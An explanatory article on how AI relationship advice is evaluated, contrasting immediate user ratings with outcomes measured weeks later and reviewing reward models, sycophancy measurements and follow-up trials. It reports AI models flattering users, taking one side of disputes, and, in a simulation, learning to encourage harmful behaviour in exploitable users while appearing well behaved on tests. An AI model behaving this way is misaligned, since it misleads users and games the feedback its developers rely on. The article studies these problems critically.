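# Judging AI Relationship Advice by What Happens Months Later

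## How chatbots give relationship advice and how that advice is judged

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about relationships, including whether to leave a partner, how to end a quarrel and how to reply to a message. Each chatbot uses a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a conversation. Its developer then trains it further to give answers that people find useful, which requires a way to decide which of two answers is better. For relationship advice, a person or another AI model usually judges the answers from the conversation alone. These judgments rarely take into account what later happened to the couple, whereas researchers who test couples therapy follow up with the couples months or years later.

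### How common the requests are

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, draws on a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only unique users left about 639,000 conversations. An automatic classifier identified about 6% of these, or roughly 38,000, in which someone asked what they personally should do. Relationships made up 12% of those requests, behind health (27%) and careers (26%), which is about 4,500 conversations, or 0.7% of the 639,000.

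The count is narrow because Anthropic left out questions that sought information or opinions in general terms and filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A question about whether to take a job in a city where the user's husband refuses to live may well have counted under careers. The share of conversations also can't be read as a share of people, since someone whose sampled conversation was about a spreadsheet may have asked about a quarrel the week before.

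A survey that YouGov ran in May 2026 for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center gives a better figure for the share of people who discuss relationship problems with AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the center's report, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to AI in the previous six months for social or emotional purposes, which included amusing themselves. Of that group, 29% had talked with it about problems in their personal relationships, or about 8% of internet-using adults. In October 2026 the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, published a poll of 2,000 British adults that asked a broader question. In that poll, 21% said they use chatbots for personal guidance of any kind, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*.

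People want different things from the chatbot. The uses described in the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are helping people communicate with dating partners* (2026) include writing a dating profile and decoding messages. One respondent in the Elon survey described arguments with a boyfriend over how often to be intimate, a subject the respondent never raised with friends, and wrote that the AI "validates my feelings with reasoning." Another had asked how to fix a relationship and "what did I do wrong?" Some people have the chatbot write their messages for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations, describes users who asked for ready-to-send romantic messages over fifty or a hundred exchanges. They also got emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. In most such conversations the chatbot has only one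 person's account and cannot get the other's.

### Two answers to one quarrel

In a hypothetical case, a user writes to a chatbot in November that their partner has cancelled a weekend away for the third time this year. They quarrelled, the partner went to stay with a friend, and the user asks whether to leave for good. In answer A, the chatbot agrees that the partner is at fault because three cancelled weekends show a lack of respect, and says the user deserves better. In answer B, it asks what the partner would say about the weekends and suggests a conversation before any decision. The user, still angry, rates A higher. By spring the couple may have separated or reconciled, and either could have left the user better or worse off, but nobody records the outcome.

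The case does not show that B was the better answer. If the cancelled weekends are part of a long history of contempt, or if the partner is violent, then encouraging one more conversation could do harm, and A's bluntness may be what the user needed. The rating cannot settle which answer was better, because the user gave it before seeing how things turned out.

*Immediate satisfaction* is how the user rates the advice during or just after the conversation, by a thumbs up, a survey score or a choice between two answers. A *delayed outcome* is a measured state of the person or the relationship weeks, months or years after the advice. Researchers can collect both from the same people. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, surveying participants right after a chat and again two to three weeks later.

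Survey answers about AI advice are something closer to remembered satisfaction than to delayed outcomes. In the Elon survey, 77% of those who use AI for social or emotional purposes said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with it, and 71% agreed that it gives them good advice. In the British poll, 54% of those who use AI for personal advice called it more helpful than their family and friends. Some of these people may have had later events in mind, but each respondent decided what counted as "helpful", and a person can remember a conversation as helpful without comparing the relationship before and after it.

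Among the Elon respondents, 35% also said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. AI researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts warrant. Anthropic gives the example of a model that agrees a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user (manipulating them into doubting their own memory or judgement) after hearing only one side. The company found sycophancy more often in relationship conversations than in personal guidance as a whole. Its automatic classifier checked whether the model was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

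Agreeing with the user is sycophantic only when the user's account doesn't support the agreement. Answer A is sycophantic if three cancelled weekends are too little to justify such a firm verdict, but the same verdict would be fair if the user had described a beating. Sycophancy is a property of the answer, so a careful reader can judge it from the transcript that same evening, but an answer without it can still fail to help the couple.

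### From a judgement to a trained model

The user's rating matters beyond this one conversation because developers train models on judgements like it. *Preference learning* is the general name for training a model on judgements of which answers are better, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sharma and colleagues outline the common procedure. Applied to the quarrel, it goes like this:

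1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same message, here A and B.
2. Someone judges which is better. This may be the user, but it is often a paid rater, who reads a stranger's quarrel and knows neither partner.
3. The developer collects a large number of such judgements and trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. For any message and answer, the reward model produces a single number, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer.
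4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

In the usual version of step 3, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted probability that a judge will prefer one answer to the other. If the reward model gives A the score r_A and B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

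The formula comes from work on paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign a higher probability to the choices that judges made. If judges chose answers like A over answers like B in 73 of every 100 comparable quarrels, the trained reward model should score A about one point above B.

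The reward model can then score answers to quarrels that no person has rated, so whatever made people prefer A also shapes the chatbot's answers in other conversations. The chatbot becomes clearer and warmer if people preferred A for those qualities, but more inclined to take the user's side if they preferred A for doing that. A single score does not separate the two reasons, and no term in the formula refers to anything that happened after the judgement.

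Users give a thumbs up to a single answer, without comparing it to an alternative. Developers can train on these ratings too, though outsiders often cannot tell how much a given company does so. On claude.ai, clicking either thumb shares the conversation with Anthropic, which describes using shared conversations to test whether newer models are less sycophantic than older ones. A click can therefore affect a model indirectly, by showing the developer where the model goes wrong.

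### AI graders and written principles

User ratings are now one of several inputs in training. Developers also write documents, called specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and they generate training material from them. Sharma and colleagues call this a substantial change from training on human feedback alone, but add that human feedback still plays a central role.

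Anthropic has applied the method to relationship advice. The company created artificial scenarios in which a user seeks guidance, had Claude write two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well they followed the company's constitution. As in RLHF, the procedure starts from two answers and a judgement, but the judgement comes from an AI model applying a written standard rather than from an angry user. If such a grader applied a principle against confident verdicts on one-sided accounts to the quarrel over the weekends, it would probably rate B higher.

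This addresses much of the worry about ratings, because a developer who thinks that users reward flattery can train against it now, without waiting to see how anyone's relationship turns out. However, the grader reads the same transcript as the user and has no more information about what happens months later. It rates B higher because the people who wrote its principles believe that such advice serves a couple better in the long run. That belief is reasonable but may be wrong for some quarrels, and an AI grader would then repeat the mistake far more consistently than human raters, who disagree with one another.

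Developers mostly lack the information needed to check this belief. Sharma and colleagues write that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so a model that scores well against them may still fail to serve users' long-term interests. Anthropic acknowledges that it studied only transcripts, which limits what it can learn about how people acted on the guidance, and proposes follow-up interviews with users.

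Transcripts occasionally show what happened after a user followed the AI's advice. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages the AI drafted and then expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me." Such reports come only from people who returned to the chatbot and mentioned the outcome. Someone whose message was well received may have had no reason to bring it up again, and someone whose relationship ended may have stopped using the chatbot, so a developer cannot tell from these reports how often the advice turned out badly.

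### Comparing answers months later

To compare the two answers by their results, a researcher would need many users, some who had received answers like A and others who had received answers like B, because one couple would prove very little. The researcher would contact them again in spring and give them a *relationship satisfaction scale*, a tested questionnaire that scores a partner's view of the relationship. The result would be a difference between the two groups' average scores, and whether a difference of three points is large depends on the questionnaire.

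Researchers deal with this by calculating an *effect size*, written d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In an invented example, if the people who got B average 103 points in spring, the people who got A average 100, and the standard deviation is 15, then d is 3/15, or 0.2. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

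The two groups' scores overlap even when the effect is large. If d is 0.2 and scores follow a bell curve, a random person from group B would score higher than a random person from group A about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the advice made no difference. If d is 0.8, the figure is about 71%. No single user could notice an effect of 0.2, but it could still matter to a company whose chatbot answers a very large number of such questions.

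Because d does not depend on any particular questionnaire's scale, a researcher can also use it to compare the ratings from the first evening with the scores from spring. Answer A might lead by 0.5 in the evening and trail by 0.2 in spring, or it might lead at both times.

### Three questions

The risk of relying on user ratings depends on whether they agree with how people fare months later. If the answers people like at the time also tend to leave them better off later, developers lose little by relying on ratings, and the lack of data on later outcomes has few practical consequences. If the two measures often conflict, training on ratings will make later outcomes worse. The measures may also be unrelated, in which case training on ratings would make a chatbot more pleasing without affecting whether its advice works.

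It is hard to judge the advice by what happens months later. Some people stop answering surveys, and they may differ from those who continue. Relationships also improve or fail for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. The user in the example acted on only one of the two answers, so even a complete record of the couple's winter would not show what would have happened if the user had followed the other.

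Training a model on how relationships turn out months later would be difficult. Preference learning needs many judgements, each tied to a particular answer, but the developer would learn the outcome for only a fraction of users. By then, a user may have asked the chatbot about the same partner twenty more times, and the developer may have replaced the model that wrote the answer.

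## What immediate satisfaction rewards

Relationship advice is about the future, so anyone who rates it immediately is partly guessing. The user whose partner cancelled three weekends can tell at once whether an answer is clear and makes them feel understood, but not yet whether leaving would be a relief or a mistake. Their rating for "helpfulness" mixes what they have observed with what they expect. Researchers call this foresight feedback, and they call feedback from someone who has seen the consequences hindsight feedback.

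The user's expectation is also based on one side of the story, which the chatbot often accepts. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave an AI model 1,591 pairs of accounts, each pair describing the same conflict from opposing sides. The conflicts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, told both people that they were not at fault in about 25% of the pairs. That may be fair in some disputes, but in the others one person has received a wrong verdict that they have good reason to like, and nothing in the conversation would lead them to rate it lower.

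In *Do LLMs Give Good Romantic Relationship Advice?*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, participants were highly satisfied with romantic advice written by language models. Those who were more satisfied also thought the model was more reliable and helpful, and participants' general attitude to language models improved after they saw the advice. These ratings shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence, because a participant who liked the tone of an answer could also have rated it as more reliable without being able to check whether the advice was sound.

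### Feeling right and making amends

High ratings would matter less if the answers people liked also led them to treat the other person well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 American participants.

In the first two experiments, participants read one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined being the person who wrote it. The forum had judged that person in the wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. Each participant then read an answer that either approved of the writer's behaviour or condemned it. The first experiment also varied the answer's tone, either warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The second varied the label, so some participants believed a person had written the answer and others believed an AI had.

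In the third experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as one about relationship boundaries or leaving someone out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treated them as the opposite, according to the instructions in a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

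Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how good the answer was. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged those three responses into a score for willingness to repair the conflict. The table gives the effect of an approving answer compared with a condemning one, in points on a seven-point scale.

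| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair | Quality of answer | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, label varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about own conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants who received approval also trusted the source's competence and integrity more. In the two imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the messages written after condemnation contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after approval.

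If each group in the live chat had about 400 people, the published confidence intervals imply effect sizes (d) of roughly 0.26 for the drop in willingness to repair, 0.33 for the rise in rated quality, and 0.63 for the belief in being right. By Cohen's rule of thumb, the first two are small and the third is medium. A developer who looked only at the quality ratings would have seen a modest improvement and no sign that users were leaving the chat less ready to apologise.

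Quality ratings also depended on who participants thought had written the answer. Those who believed a person had written it rated the same text 0.64 points higher than those who believed an AI had. But this belief did not detectably change the answer's influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The warm tone made no detectable difference to those judgements either.

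The approving chatbot was not unusually flattering for its time. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models between March and August 2025 and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. On 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. This is weak evidence of bias, because a model answering at random would have scored about 50% and the test contained no posts where the forum had taken the writer's side. The comparison with human answers to general advice questions is stronger evidence, since the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did.

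The experiments compare approval with condemnation, so they leave out answers like B in the quarrel over the weekends, where the chatbot asks about the partner's view without giving a verdict. The half-point gap in the live chat could mean that approval discourages people from making amends, that condemnation encourages them, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral answers, but participants often read them as approval. If that is generally true, a chatbot that merely avoids taking sides may still leave users feeling vindicated.

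Willingness to repair is also an intention, which participants reported within minutes of the chat. The researchers didn't check whether anyone apologised. At the end they told all participants that they had fixed the chatbot's stance in advance, which was ethically necessary but would have made any later follow-up harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues did study longer exposure, and *Tailored to you* (2026) cites their work as evidence that such exposure can affect people's satisfaction with their social lives. An apology also isn't always a good result. The experiment kept to fairly low-stakes conflicts, but for someone with a violent partner, becoming less willing to apologise could be the first sign of progress.

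### Thumbs up before and after regret

Real users show a similar pattern, with one exception. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. A chatbot creates this risk when it tells a user what an absent partner secretly feels, declares the partner a narcissist or writes the whole break-up message. In the study's larger sample of 1.5 million conversations, the risk was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it was moderate or severe in about 8%, compared with below 1% in software development.

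Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had already happened. Among these, the share of thumbs up was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that did not fit their values, often expressing regret, but it was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

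The low ratings partly reflect how the researchers found those conversations. An AI classifier identified misguided actions largely by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice seldom rate it highly. Even so, unlike most raters, these users had sent the message and seen how the other person took it before rating, so their ratings included some information about the result.

Users with false beliefs had also seen consequences, and some had ended relationships or confronted people. Most still believed what the chatbot had confirmed, so they had no reason to think the advice had failed. If a chatbot persuades a user that a faithful partner is cheating and the user leaves, the user may be just as grateful six months later. Asking people to rate the same advice again after a delay would catch a message the user regrets sending but could easily miss this case. Detecting it would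 require a measure other than the user's opinion of the advice.

Both kinds of confirmed harm were rare. Sharma and colleagues found adopted false beliefs in about one conversation in 2,000 and misguided actions in about one in 5,600 in their sample of 1.5 million, though they regard these rates as lower bounds. The link with ratings is only a correlation. Users choose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Users may have liked getting a direct reply, whatever its content. Sharma and colleagues also say the ratings might reflect a genuine and lasting wish to let someone else decide.

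### Ratings as a training signal

Researchers first used simulations to study what happens when a developer trains a model directly on such ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user told a therapist-like chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and gave a thumbs up if the chatbot supported them. The model at first gave mostly responsible answers, but within a few rounds of training it had learned to encourage the harmful behavior.

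The researchers then had only 2% of simulated users reward this kind of encouragement. The model learned to pick out those users from cues in their background, such as a tendency to depend on the therapist, and encouraged them while treating everyone else properly. Its average behaviour looked fine, and it often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy. However, another AI model played the users, and the researchers had designed the feedback to be exploitable. They expected a significant fraction of real people in such conversations to reward difficult truths. The experiment shows how training responds to bad feedback but doesn't estimate how common such feedback is.

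A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These are all risky responses to someone in the middle of a quarrel. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

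OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not isolate the effect of the thumbs, and it named changes to ChatGPT's memory and the use of fresher data as other possible contributors. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the simulation that training on ratings causes sycophancy, but better evidence of how a company can miss the problem. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched anyway because users had responded well. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and it has since said that it would add one that does.

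OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, then used them again, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, to check whether the training had worked. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on a test of whether it pleases them.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch advice that users come to regret, but not beliefs that they never discover are false.

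A few months later, OpenAI announced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that ChatGPT should not answer yes or no when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" It should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons. OpenAI also wrote that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. This rule resembles answer B and rests on the company's view that a chatbot should guide people through personal decisions without deciding for them. OpenAI offered no data comparing how people fared after a direct answer with how they fared after a series of questions.

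In the same announcement, OpenAI described users who return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This is a doubtful measure of relationship advice. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, participants whose chatbot took their side were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions, but they were also less willing to repair the conflict. OpenAI added that less time in the product often means it has worked, which fits a person who asked for help with a difficult conversation and then had it.

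Developers do not usually train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so it matters how a more carefully built reward model scores the same kinds of answer. Sharma and colleagues tested one at Anthropic, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes N answers to one message, the preference model scores them all, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. With a larger N, that answer is picked from more candidates, so it more strongly reflects what the preference model favours.

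Suppose half of a chatbot's answers to a certain message are disempowering, and a preference model chooses one of N sampled answers. If disempowerment doesn't affect the choice, half of the chosen answers will be disempowering for any N. If the model always chooses an answer that isn't disempowering when there is one, it chooses a disempowering answer only when all N are disempowering. For a share p, the rate is then p^N, which is about 6% when p is one half and N is 4. If the model always chooses a disempowering answer when there is one, the rate rises to 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 94%.

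The researchers ran the test on 360 artificial conversations chosen for their tendency to produce disempowering answers, with up to 32 answers to each. As N grew, the rate under the standard preference model changed little. This is a better result than the thumbs data might suggest, since a model that simply copied users' clicks would probably have raised the rate. But the preference model is a poor safeguard, because a chatbot that already tended to decide for people would continue to do so. The flat average may also hide increases in some conversations and decreases in others, and the AI grader that labelled the answers was noisy. It sometimes classed the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best."

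### Training against agreement

Before retraining Claude for relationship advice, Anthropic used a classifier to measure sycophancy and found it in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all personal guidance conversations. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. In some relationship chats, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

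Anthropic attributes part of this to pressure from users. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Some criticised Claude's first assessment, and others supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Across guidance conversations, the sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

The extra pushback alone explains little of the gap. If pushback doubles the rate of sycophancy from 9% to 18% in every area, six more percentage points of pushback would add only about half a percentage point of sycophancy, but the rate in relationship conversations was 16 points higher than the overall rate. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in these conversations, or something else about them produces most of the sycophancy. Anthropic's own explanation includes the second possibility, because it also mentions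 that Claude gets only one side of the story and that its training encourages empathy.

Later answers in a conversation may also be worse than the first, even when the user doesn't argue. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash 2,400 prompts about romantic problems and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" The second answers accepted the user's premises more often than the first. The study was small, and its automatic scores for accepting premises often differed from human scores.

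Anthropic trained its next models on artificial scenarios that included the patterns of pushback it had found. To test the result, the company gave the new model the first part of real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, presented the earlier replies as the new model's own, and let it continue. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other kinds of guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

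The rate halved in these deliberately difficult conversations, so it did not necessarily fall from 25% to 12.5% in everyday relationship chats. Much else changes between one model and the next, and Anthropic does not say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The improvement was also measured only in transcripts, so it does not show whether anyone's relationship went better.

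### What the ratings get right

Naveed and Fain's experiments with people are evidence against ignoring user satisfaction or distrusting answers that users like. They randomly assigned 200 participants to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to prioritize accuracy over agreement while staying respectful, two had instructions to be agreeable to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions.

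Participants nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most agreeable version 4.47. For satisfaction, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 and the ordinary version 4.41. They may have been right to dislike the accuracy-first version's manner. The researchers could not separate the effect of disagreeing from the effect of how it disagreed, and a chatbot can tell someone that they were unkind to their partner without sounding cold.

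The less popular version didn't give better practical help either. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the final emails were about equally good across versions. The tasks were easy and had nothing to do with love, but the result is a reason not to treat a low rating as a sign of useful honesty.

Neither of the deliberately agreeable versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary one for respect, trust or satisfaction. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, so users may have had as much agreement as they wanted. If relationship advice works the same way, a developer could remove the most extreme flattery without lowering the chatbot's ratings much, and would face a trade-off only when it made the chatbot noticeably more critical than people are used to.

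Satisfaction also helps keep users in the conversation long enough to receive good advice. A user who feels judged by the first reply may close the chat before reading a better second one. One who feels heard may stay and mention something they left out, such as that the partner who cancelled the weekends also controls their money, which should change the answer. A chatbot that has learned to hold its position against every objection would handle this new information badly, so Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-first version to reconsider when a user offered new evidence or a valid reason.

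Users can tell when a chatbot has misread a message, ignored the question or suggested a reply that sounds nothing like them. OpenAI still describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. Users will also make some good predictions about how advice will turn out. A person who rates "talk to him again" poorly may have had that talk ten times already, and may know far better than the chatbot how another would go.

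## What follow-up studies of AI advice have found

A user who rates advice while still angry may be wrong about how well it will work. Checking requires a *follow-up*, a planned later measurement of the same people. Since 2024, several research teams have had people talk to a chatbot about personal problems and then measured how they were doing days or weeks later. The longest of these trials that deals with romantic relationships lasted about five weeks.

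### Following the advice without feeling better

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the largest of these trials in July 2025, with 2,302 adults who broadly matched the British population. Each participant chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that topic. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine versions of a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o. In eight versions, the chatbot discussed the participant's problem, with differences in whether it had instructions to stress safety, instructions to suggest concrete steps, and access to the participant's personal details. In the ninth, participants talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

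Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who also received advice because GPT-4o tends to make suggestions whatever the subject. Among people who talked about relationships, 70.5% said they had followed the advice. Participants were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it.

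The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into a single well-being score. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than people who had discussed a hobby, probably in part because the hobby chats cheered people up. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a plausible range from 0.07 points worse to 0.04 points better. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so these differences are very small.

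Mood at the end of the chats was a misleading measure here because it made them look worse than they were, the opposite of what happens with flattery. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that discussing problems, such as a failing relationship, was harmful and not just unpleasant, but two weeks later it had made no detectable difference.

People who followed the advice had higher well-being afterward than people who didn't, and they rated the advice about one point higher out of five when asked whether it had made them feel better. The pattern was at least as strong among people in the hobby group who followed suggestions about their hobbies, so it doesn't by itself show that the advice worked. Perhaps doing almost anything new helps a little, or people who are ready to change are more likely both to act and to improve. A company that surveyed only the users who had taken its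 chatbot's advice would mistake either effect for good advice.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can show that talking to one about a problem was no better than talking to one about a hobby, but not whether either was better than not using a chatbot. Participants also reported whether they had followed the advice, and nobody checked their answers. Someone who was told to "communicate more openly" and then talked with their partner could truthfully say they had followed the advice, even if they had planned the talk before the chat.

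The overall result could also hide a larger effect on people with relationship problems. Suppose that a third of the participants who received advice had discussed relationships and that advice on other subjects had no effect. An average gain of 0.04 would then mean a gain of 0.12 among those who discussed relationships, and an average loss of 0.07 would mean a loss of 0.21. Neither would be large. The score also measured well-being in general, and a person can sleep well and enjoy work while a relationship gets worse.

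### A chatbot against a writing exercise

A smaller trial did measure the relationship. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) recruited people in a relationship who had a specific problem they wanted to work on. They randomly assigned 130 to talk to Amanda and 128 to do a writing exercise of similar length. Amanda was a version of GPT-4o instructed to act as a relationship therapist, ask one question at a time, and give no advice until at least ten exchanges had passed. In the writing exercise, participants described a recent disagreement, imagined how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone would see it, and planned how to take that view in the next two weeks.

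Participants rated Amanda well, giving it 4.19 out of 5 for usability, 3.99 out of 5 for therapeutic skills and 4.75 out of 6 for how well they had worked together. But on nearly every measure, the chatbot helped no more than the writing exercise. The researchers had predicted that it would help more because it responds to what people say. The table gives the average scores for relationship satisfaction, measured with four questions, and for distress about the problem.

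| Measure | Group | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship satisfaction | Amanda | 15.89 | 16.30 | 16.46 |
| Relationship satisfaction | Writing | 16.58 | 16.75 | 16.95 |
| Distress about the problem | Amanda | 3.92 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| Distress about the problem | Writing | 3.50 | 3.37 | 2.82 |

Relationship satisfaction rose by 0.57 points in the Amanda group and by 0.37 in the writing group. Scores had a standard deviation of about 4.4 at the start, so the chatbot's extra gain is an effect size (d) of roughly 0.05, which could easily be chance. The Amanda group did better than the writing group on one measure just after the session, reporting less of a pattern in which the partner presses for a discussion and they withdraw. Two weeks later, that difference was no longer statistically significant.

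Vowels and colleagues conclude that the two interventions were comparably effective. The data are consistent with this, but with about 120 people per group at follow-up, the trial could have missed a small advantage for either one. It also cannot establish that either was effective, because every participant did one or the other, leaving no untreated group for comparison. People sign up for a study like this when something is bothering them, and many such problems ease within two weeks without help.

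Right after the session, participants in both groups reported almost no change in general well-being or in how they and their partner coped with stress together, but both measures had improved two weeks later. The delay makes sense for coping, since nobody had spent time with their partner between the first two questionnaires. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Amanda*, a 2025 study of a spoken version of the chatbot by Vowels, Sweeney and Vowels, found a similar delay. Participants felt better about their specific problem at once, while broader measures of the relationship improved only later. If the advice caused these changes, a rating collected at the end of the chat is too early to show them.

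The trial of the written version excluded anyone who reported violence, threats or frequent emotional abuse. This was sensible, but it removed the people for whom a suggestion to talk things over is most likely to be wrong. The analysis also covered only people who finished their assigned task, so someone who found Amanda useless and quit partway through would not have counted against it. An *intention-to-treat* analysis avoids this problem by comparing everyone as randomly assigned, whether or not they finished.

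### Recovery without a chatbot

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, did include people who got no help. They studied 254 adults in the United States and Britain whose relationships had ended almost 18 months earlier on average. They assigned 121 to a single session with a chatbot called overit and 133 to surveys alone.

The chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, led each user through about 20 minutes of conversation. It first asked about the breakup and looked for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough". It then asked for evidence for and against the belief, suggested other explanations of what had happened, and helped the user put any new view into words. Menzel and colleagues worried that a model asked to comfort and challenge someone at the same time would mostly comfort them, so they gave the chatbot instructions for only one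 stage at a time. A separate request to the model checked whether the user had named a belief, and the conversation could not go past the second stage until they had.

Participants filled in a 16-question scale of distress about the breakup before the session, a week later and again about 36 days later. Both groups started at around 35 points.

| Time of follow-up | Average fall, chatbot | Average fall, surveys only | Effect size (d) |
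|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.23 | 3.68 | 0.70 |
| About 36 days | 9.84 | 7.26 | 0.26 |

The chatbot's advantage shrank by more than half because the others improved, while the people who had used it kept almost exactly the improvement they had after a week. On these figures, the chatbot mainly helped people feel better sooner. That is worth having, but someone who looked only at the first week would have overestimated its lasting effect.

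The surveys-only group also suggests why the Amanda trial needed a similar group. After a week, 68.5% of the people who only answered questions were less distressed than before, compared with 84.8% of chatbot users. Without a comparison group, Menzel and colleagues could have reported that five in six chatbot users improved, even though most of those users would probably have improved anyway.

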